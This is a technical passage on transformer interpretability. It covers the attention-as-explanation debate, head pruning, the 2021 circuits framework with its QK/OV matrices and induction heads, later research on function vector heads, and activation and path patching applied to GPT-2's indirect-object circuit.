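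The mixing of information between positions, the likely cause of the trouble, also occurs in transformers, as Abnar and Zuidema's verb task showed. Different attention weights can also produce the same output in a single transformer head. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes how Brunner and colleagues separated a transformer's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't.

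The second part exists because the weights can outnumber the equations they must satisfy. A head in BERT-base copies vectors of 64 numbers. In a text of 128 tokens, the 128 weights for one position must produce 64 particular numbers and add up to one, which makes 65 equations. The weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output, as long as none becomes negative. This holds for every head, however it was trained, if the text is long enough.

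More direct evidence about transformers comes from head pruning, in which researchers remove whole heads and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a large English–French translation model and a BERT-base model trained to judge sentence pairs, without retraining either model afterward.

When Michel and colleagues removed one head at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of its 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of those improved the translations. In BERT, they could reduce any single layer from 12 heads to its best one without a significant loss. The translation model's decoder was more sensitive. Keeping only one head in the last layer that attends from the decoder to the source sentence lowered the model's BLEU score by at least 13.5 points,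 from about 36. BLEU measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

The effects above come from changing one head or one layer. Michel and colleagues also pruned heads across the whole network, in order of a gradient-based importance score. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance noticeably declined. Performance dropped sharply beyond that, which means many heads that seem dispensable individually cannot all be removed together.

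In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads from English–Russian translation models. They attached a gate to each head and continued training with a penalty on open gates, so the model gradually learned to work without most heads.

| Researchers | Model | Heads removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | English–French translation, all heads | 20% | None noticeable |
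| Michel and colleagues | BERT, sentence pairs | 40% | None noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian, encoder, standard translation data | 38 of 48 (79%) | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian, encoder, film subtitles | 44 of 48 (92%) | 0.25 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian, all heads, standard translation data | 118 of 144 (82%) | 0.7 BLEU |

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified heads with recognisable functions. Some attended to the next or previous word, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. These specialised heads tended to be pruned last, and every function was still present when 17 of the subtitle model's 48 encoder heads remained. This is better evidence that the patterns matter than an attention map is.

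But Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they closed the gates, so the pruned model differs somewhat from the original. Some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. Their figures show how few heads a translation model can work with, while those of Michel and colleagues are closer to what a finished model depends on. Neither experiment tests individual attention weights. Removing a head removes everything it copies, so the result doesn't show whether the word with the most attention was responsible for a particular translation.

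### What the debate settled

By 2022, both sides agreed that attention in recurrent classifiers is an unreliable ranking of which words matter, especially when the network mixes words before the attention layer. They also agreed that a model can make nearly the same predictions with different attention, even when it is trained to produce that attention, though this is harder than the first experiments suggested. Pruthi and colleagues had also shown that an auditor can't rely on attention maps from a developer with a reason to deceive.

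Whether these results show that attention "is not explanation" depends on the definition of explanation. If an explanation has to be faithful and unique, attention fails on many of these tasks. If it only has to be plausible, the adversarial experiments are irrelevant, but attention then needs to be tested with people. It might not pass that test either, since Bibal and colleagues cite work on LSTMs in which much of the attention went to punctuation.

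They also distinguish local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which describe a model's general behaviour. The 2019 dispute was about local explanations. The grammatical heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT are evidence about its general behaviour, so they can be real even if attention maps explain individual predictions poorly. Bibal and colleagues conclude that how useful attention is depends on the task, and that it seems most useful for grammar.

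There may be little reason to use attention just to find out which input words led to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova argued this in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) and recommended input-attribution (or saliency) methods instead, such as gradients and deleting words. These methods are designed to measure an input's effect on the output through the whole network, while an attention weight describes one step within it. I find their argument persuasive for that purpose, but attribution scores need checking too, and they don't reveal the mechanism that connects a word to the prediction.

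The general question never got a definitive answer. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no conclusive theoretical support for either side. In February 2019, Jain and Wallace mainly studied small BiLSTMs, while the leading language model was the newly announced GPT-2.

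## The 2021 mathematical framework for small transformers

Removing a head can show that a model depends on it, but not what the head computes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to work out what heads compute from the model's weights. They compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They studied transformers with two layers or fewer and left out the MLP blocks, which they had found much harder to understand.

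"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also omits bias terms and normalisation from its equations, because they complicate the algebra without changing the basic analysis. Once the attention weights are known, every remaining step multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix or adds vectors together. A researcher can therefore multiply a chain of these matrices into one and look up its effect on any token.

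Most of the models had 12 heads in each layer. Each head used 64-dimensional queries, keys and values, and the residual stream had 768 dimensions (12 × 64). The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 40 can directly read what layer 2 wrote. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the "virtual weights" between them, which measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later one reads.

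A head with 64-dimensional vectors uses only a small part of a 768-dimensional stream, so two heads can write to separate parts without affecting each other. But the stream is crowded in full-size models. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 blocks with a total of 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative.

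The individual numbers in the residual stream also have no special status. If someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix to compensate, the model would produce the same outputs from different numbers, so there is little reason to expect the 300th number, for example, to stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied the weights that connect parts of the model instead.

### QK and OV circuits

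A head's query for position i is W_Q xᵢ and its key for position j is W_K xⱼ, where x is the residual stream vector. The attention score is their dot product:

score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, so many different pairs would give the same attention. (The weights can absorb the constant factor 1/√dₖ.) A head also multiplies each vector by W_V to get a value, and W_O then expands the result back to the width of the stream. What the head adds depends on these two matrices only through their product, W_O W_V. The sizes below are for the 12-head models.

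| Matrix | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|
| W_E (embedding) | 768 × 50,000 | Converts a token into a stream vector |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 each | Read the query, key and value from the stream |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | Writes the head's result to the stream |
| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | 768 × 768 | Gives the attention score for two stream vectors |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768 | Gives what the head adds when it attends to a vector |
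| W_U (unembedding) | 50,000 × 768 | Converts a stream vector into logits |
| QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 50,000 × 50,000 | Gives the attention score for two tokens |
| OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E | 50,000 × 50,000 | Gives the effect of an attended token on every logit |

Ferrando and colleagues call the two 768 × 768 matrices the QK and OV circuits, while Elhage and colleagues use those names for the two large tables in the last rows. Each of those tables has about 2.5 billion entries, but the entries cannot vary independently because the head passes everything through vectors of 64 numbers.

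The QK and OV circuits both include the embedding matrix W_E, but the QK circuit uses the head's W_Q and W_K matrices, while the OV circuit uses its W_V and W_O matrices. Two heads could therefore have identical attention maps while one raises the logit of each token it attends to and the other lowers it.

### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately converts it back into logits:

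logits = W_U W_E t

where t is a list of 50,000 numbers with a 1 in the current token's place and zeros elsewhere. Since no information arrives from other positions, the best such a model can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same term appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, where it covers whatever bigram statistics the other parts leave out.

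With one attention layer, the logits are W_U × (1 + heads) × W_E t. Multiplying out the bracket gives a separate term for each route from an input token to the logits, a step that Elhage and colleagues named path expansion. For position i:

logits = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

The first term is the direct path. In the second, Aʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives from position i to position j, and the bracket is that head's OV circuit. Each head's contribution therefore involves an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues called this triple a skip-trigram, because other tokens can come between the first two. In one of their examples, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

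Skip-trigrams also produce characteristic errors. Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Full attention to "keep" might then add 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to the logit of "bay" (the numbers are invented).

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The head raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises the incorrect phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The current token, "in" or "at", affects only the attention weight, which scales the head's additions to "mind" and "bay" equally, so the head raises "mind" more than "bay" after either word. The direct path or another head can partly correct this. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the tables, but thought these heads probably still helped the model overall. They did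 not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

### Testing a head for copying

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. When a head attended to a token, it raised that token's logit, and it mostly attended to tokens that could plausibly come next. One kind of head completed rare names that the tokenizer had split. For example, the tokenizer kept " Ralph" whole after a space but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", such a head attended to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

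Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to find copying without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens, perhaps all plural words. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to the group raises the logits of the same group. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied significantly, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

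An OV matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, the OV matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this kind of exception. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on their own logits, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that attending to a token raises its own logit on average.

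Elhage and colleagues claimed to understand a one-layer model only in the way someone might understand a huge linear regression. They could explain every number in the model, but nobody could keep all the numbers in mind.

### How heads in two layers combine

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can read what heads in the first layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues called this "composition" and distinguished three types by which of the later head's matrices reads the information.

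| Type | Position where the earlier head wrote | Effect on the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The one that is attending | Changes its query, and so where it attends |
| K-composition | The one it might attend to | Changes the key there, and so where it attends |
| V-composition | The one it attends to | Changes what it copies |

V-composition makes two heads behave like one. If the first head copies from the subject of a clause and the second attends to the previous clause, together they copy from the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues called such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, as in attention rollout, but it also has an OV matrix, which is the product of the two heads' OV matrices.

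Path expansion counts these routes. With 12 heads in each layer, the logits have 13 × 13 = 169 terms: one direct path, 24 individual heads and 144 virtual heads. This count doesn't include Q- and K-composition because they act inside the attention weights. Each attention score in the second layer has its own expansion, also with 169 terms, because the query and the key can each come from the token itself or from any of the 12 first-layer heads.

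### An induction head on a repeated name

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A one-layer model generally can't do this. Suppose a text begins "Mr Dursley met Mrs D", and the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". To predict "urs", a head at the second "D" has to attend to the earlier "urs", but in the first layer the key at that position has no information about the "D" before it.

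The solution uses two heads and K-composition. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. The scores below, for the induction head in the second layer, are invented. The start token is a special token at the beginning of every text that heads can attend to when no other token is relevant.

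| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score from the second "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | nothing | 4 |
| 1 | Mr | follows the start token | 0 |
| 2 | D | follows "Mr" | 0 |
| 3 | urs | follows "D" | 8 |
| 4 | ley | follows "urs" | 0 |
| 5 | met | follows "ley" | 0 |
| 6 | Mrs | follows "met" | 0 |
| 7 | D | follows "Mrs" | 0 |

At position 7, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "D". It computes its keys from the previous-token head's output, so the query matches the key at position 3, where "urs" follows an earlier "D". After softmax, position 3 has an attention weight of 0.98. The OV circuit then copies "urs", which raises that token's logit.

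If the software appends "urs", the next query matches position 4 and the head predicts "ley". At "ley", the query matches position 5 and the head raises the logit of "met", whether or not that word fits the context. Other parts of the model have to outweigh the head when a repetition should stop. "Mrs" has not occurred earlier, so the head finds no match there and puts 90% of its attention on the start token. The vector it copies from that token is short, so it adds very little.

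If the previous-token head gives all its attention to the token before, the part of the score that comes from K-composition is

score = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK(2) W_OV(1) W_E) tⱼ₋₁

where (1) and (2) mark the layer of the head. The subscript j − 1 is the essential part, because the score for position j depends on the token before it. For induction, the matrix in the bracket must give high scores to identical tokens, and the second head's OV circuit must copy.

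Other circuits can do the same job. For example, if a model keeps position information in the residual stream, one head can find where the earlier "D" occurred and a later head can attend to the position after it. This method, which uses Q-composition, wasn't available in these models because they supplied position information only to the queries and keys.

### Evidence for induction heads in the trained model

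Elhage and colleagues looked for composition in one trained two-layer model by multiplying the matrices of each pair of heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. The only composition that stood out was K-composition between one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, these second-layer heads behaved like induction heads at repeated names such as "Dursley".

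The composition measurements later turned out to contain a software error. The corrected measurements still show strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple two-head circuit therefore leaves out part of how these heads work, although Elhage and colleagues had already found more complicated versions in other models.

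Their other tests did not depend on that calculation. One passage from a famous book was weak evidence, so they also gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Learned statistics about which words follow which don't help with random tokens, but the heads still attended to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues also applied the eigenvalue test to the two matrices that induction requires, one for matching and one for copying. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers had first picked out these heads because their K-composition was large, but that did not guarantee the result. A large matrix can have negative eigenvalues just as easily as positive ones, and nothing in the selection required the OV circuits to copy.

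Finally, they measured how much each group of terms in the path expansion helped the model's predictions. The procedure was to run the model repeatedly while keeping the attention weights fixed at their original values:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights, save what each head would add, but add zero instead. The loss (prediction error) is now that of the direct path alone.
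3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The loss now includes the individual heads.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in the virtual heads.

The virtual heads reduced the loss very little. When Elhage and colleagues divided the individual heads by layer, the second layer, which contains the induction heads, looked more important. This analysis says nothing about whether Q- and K-composition matter, since the saved attention weights already include their effects. (The attribution graphs of 2025 also keep attention fixed, with the same drawback.)

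Later work supports the view that a second layer allows new kinds of computation. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match a sequence of any fixed length, not just one token, though it doesn't prove that training will produce them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes another use of composition, in a two-layer attention-only model where heads from both layers work together to match nested brackets. Early in training, such models behave like zero-layer transformers and then like one-layer ones.

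### What this adds to the attention debate

Elhage and colleagues saw their framework as a partial answer to the dispute over attention, at least for attention-only models. If a head acts alone, its attention weights and OV circuit together determine its exact effect on the logits. An attention map shows only the weights. Because the effect also depends on the OV circuit, a large weight can have little effect, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found with BERT's separator tokens.

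Composition makes attention maps misleading in a different way. In the Dursley example, the induction head's map correctly shows that the prediction came from the earlier "urs", but it has no line to the earlier "D", which is why "urs" matched. The previous-token head's map shows every token attending to the token before it, but doesn't show what this is for.

Gradients, which critics of attention often recommended instead, can also miss the first "D". When softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to the scores hardly change the weights. At a weight of 0.98, the gradient of the weight with respect to that token's score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at a weight of 0.5. The first "D" affects the prediction through this score, so a gradient-based method may assign it little importance.

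The same problem occurs in commercial models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The attention map correctly recorded the later head's attention to "a", but that head, which often linked places to things that didn't belong with them, was responding to the information about Zambia and not to the word itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

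### MLP blocks, path counts and interference

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves out MLP blocks. In a standard layer with a residual stream of width d, the four attention matrices have 4d² weights in total. The MLP block has two matrices of size d × 4d, or 8d² weights, which is two thirds of the layer. Elhage and colleagues thought that even the remaining third couldn't be fully understood without the MLP blocks, because many attention heads exchange information with them. The algebra doesn't extend easily to these blocks because their neurons apply a nonlinear function between the two matrices, so researchers can't simply multiply the matrices together.

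The number of paths also grows exponentially with depth. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² terms in the expansion of its logits, or about 23 trillion, before counting any expansion of the attention scores. Most of these may be negligible, as the virtual heads were in the two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. Induction heads also occur in larger models, so studying small ones helped identify mechanisms to look for, even though this method can't fully explain a large network.

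Reading the largest entries in a table of weights also proved less reliable than it first appeared. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP block. On the direct path, the strongest connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only made predictions worse. They call this an interference weight. The model had 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its residual stream, so tokens had to share directions and acquired connections that served no purpose.

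Turner and colleagues expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only about 0.01, from a training loss of about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of weights helped predictions on average, so even a perfect filter would leave far more weights than anyone could read. Olah, Turner and Conerly wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that they developed attribution graphs, which follow one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers, when the leading deployed language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 96.

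## Induction heads and task circuits in trained models

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. For example, a model may translate better after a few translated sentences in the prompt.

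Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models at many points during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A third group had a modified attention mechanism.

The algebra of the 2021 framework doesn't extend easily to MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, as Elhage and colleagues had done. A head counted as an induction head if it attended from the current token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence, and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

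### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with a simple subtraction, averaged over many texts:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If the average loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. The correct token then typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

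At the start of training, the improvement between the two positions was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, then stayed there. For the large models, this rise came only 1–2% of the way through training. The change caused a visible bump in the overall training loss curve and occurred in every model with more than one layer.

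A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score. The large model predicted tokens better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction cancels it out. The score is therefore a poor measure of which of two models makes better use of a prompt.

### Six arguments for induction heads

The first argument was that induction heads formed in the same narrow window of training in which the score improved, and that neither change happened in one-layer models. The models' predictions also changed in the way induction heads would change them. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". But something else could have caused both changes. Models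 may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training for the large models, so they could not date the two changes precisely.

Next, they altered the architecture so that one layer would be enough for an induction head. They gave each head a learned number s, between 0 and 1, that mixes the previous token's key into each key:

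new key = s × the token's own key + (1 − s) × the previous token's key

One-layer models with these "smeared" keys showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing, but Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

The most direct evidence came from ablation, or removing heads from the trained model. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of these tests. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually increased in-context learning, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context. They treated the results for small models with MLP blocks as only suggestive, since attention heads and MLP blocks can produce in-context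 learning together. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to test and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the model does.

Their fourth argument used examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some induction heads did more abstract work than copying. One attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. These examples don't show how much of the model's in-context learning induction heads account for.

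The last two arguments were more theoretical. First, the known mechanism should help predict later tokens at least some of the time, and it could match meanings as easily as words if earlier layers supplied suitable vectors. Second, small and large models had very similar training curves, so the simplest assumption is that both use the same mechanism. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that large models have more heads and might build mechanisms that small ones have no room for. They rated their evidence as follows.

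| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Function vector heads

The main challenge to the claim about large models came from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads. The combined output of FV heads represents a task. For example, if a researcher takes this output from a prompt that lists pairs of opposites and inserts it while the model processes a prompt without useful examples, the model can still produce opposites.

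To find function vector (FV) heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples. The head's FV score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

They calculated an induction score and an FV score for every head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and called the top 2% on each measure induction heads or FV heads. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated, since a typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads will therefore remove some FV heads too.

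When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the models got worse at learning tasks from examples, as earlier researchers had found. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector (FV) heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

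The result differed for the in-context learning score. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing FV heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models. Learning a task from ten examples and predicting the 500th token better than the 50th are evidently different abilities, although researchers call both in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings and used the second, but many readers took their claim to be about the first.

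Induction heads may still matter for how FV heads develop. In the Pythia models, a family with public training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many FV heads started out as induction heads, but found no FV heads that later became induction heads. They conjectured that models learn the simpler mechanism first and build the more effective one from it. Removing heads from a finished model can't test this, because it would miss a mechanism needed only during training. The conjecture also doesn't explain why some FV heads never behaved like induction heads.

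Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update of its weights) and the context length predicts when induction heads form, whatever the size of the model. This fits the narrow window that Olsson and colleagues observed across very different models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a related result for a simplified transformer and task, in which the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

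Work from 2026 mostly supports the division between the two kinds of head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with "grown" models, which gain layers during training, and "looped" models, which run the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing FV heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the relative importance of the two kinds also varies with architecture. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the causal evidence as applying to the attention-only model and calls the mechanism in larger models more complex.

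The original claim therefore still holds for small attention-only models. In larger models, induction heads are common and help to predict later tokens, but they are probably not the main reason a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's largest model had 7 billion parameters, so this conclusion is uncertain for today's commercial models.

### Activation patching, step by step

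Olsson and colleagues started with a type of head and asked what it contributes. Another approach starts with a task and looks for the parts of the model that perform it, usually by activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on this sentence and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
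2. Run it on a second sentence that has the same structure but a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and save the output of every head.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the output of one head at one position with the value saved from the second sentence. Recalculate everything that comes later.
4. Record how much the difference between the two logits has changed.
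5. Repeat this for other heads and positions, and average the results over many pairs of sentences.

In an invented example, the difference is 3.5 for the first sentence and −3.5 for the second, and patching one head lowers the first to 1.4. That head accounts for 2.1 of the total gap of 7, or 30%. If patching a head changes nothing, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have compensated for it.

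A large effect doesn't show whether the head acted on the output directly or through other heads, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They replaced one head's output, held all other heads at their original values, and recorded the input that a chosen later component received. They then ran the model again, replacing only that component's input with the recorded one. This isolates the head's effect on the later component, including any effect that passes through MLP blocks between them.

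### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

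GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Across all the sentences, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes that name about 35 times as likely as the other. These figures compare only the two names, and the correct one's average probability was just 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is about 80%.

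Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, first finding the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on. This produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, heads and layers are numbered from zero, so 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each token which token came before it |
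| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Find the earlier occurrence of a repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Find the token after that earlier occurrence |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
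| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

In the sentence about Mary and John, the previous-token heads act first. At "went", they write that the previous token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads attend to "went". Both groups write information about where "John" appeared before.

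The model makes its prediction at the final word, "to". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from there to the second "John" and copy the information that it is a repeat. The name movers use this information in their queries, so they attend little to either mention of John and more to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" in sentences of this kind. They raise the logit of "Mary", and the negative name movers push it back down a little. Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

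Patching also showed that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position information, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Reversing only the information about which name was repeated reduced the difference to 1.77.

The induction heads would normally make the model more likely to predict "went" after "John", but here later heads use their output to locate the first "John". A head's behavior on random tokens is therefore not enough to determine what it contributes to a particular task.

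### How good is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, and theirs did well on two of them.

Wang and colleagues first tested faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, a method called mean ablation, and the logit difference fell by 0.46. The circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. It contains 18% of the model's 144 heads, but includes each one only at the positions where it matters, which is 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They left the MLP blocks intact in this test. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit is not a full account of the computation.

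A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete, because a model might contain two copies of the same mechanism and the circuit only one. If a circuit is complete, removing any set of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over, which shows why this test is necessary. The full circuit, including the backup heads, passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make it fail, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

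The third test, minimality, checks that no head is superfluous. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value, which is a low threshold.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, differing from the full model by about 0.1 compared with 0.46. However, it did much worse on the simpler completeness tests.

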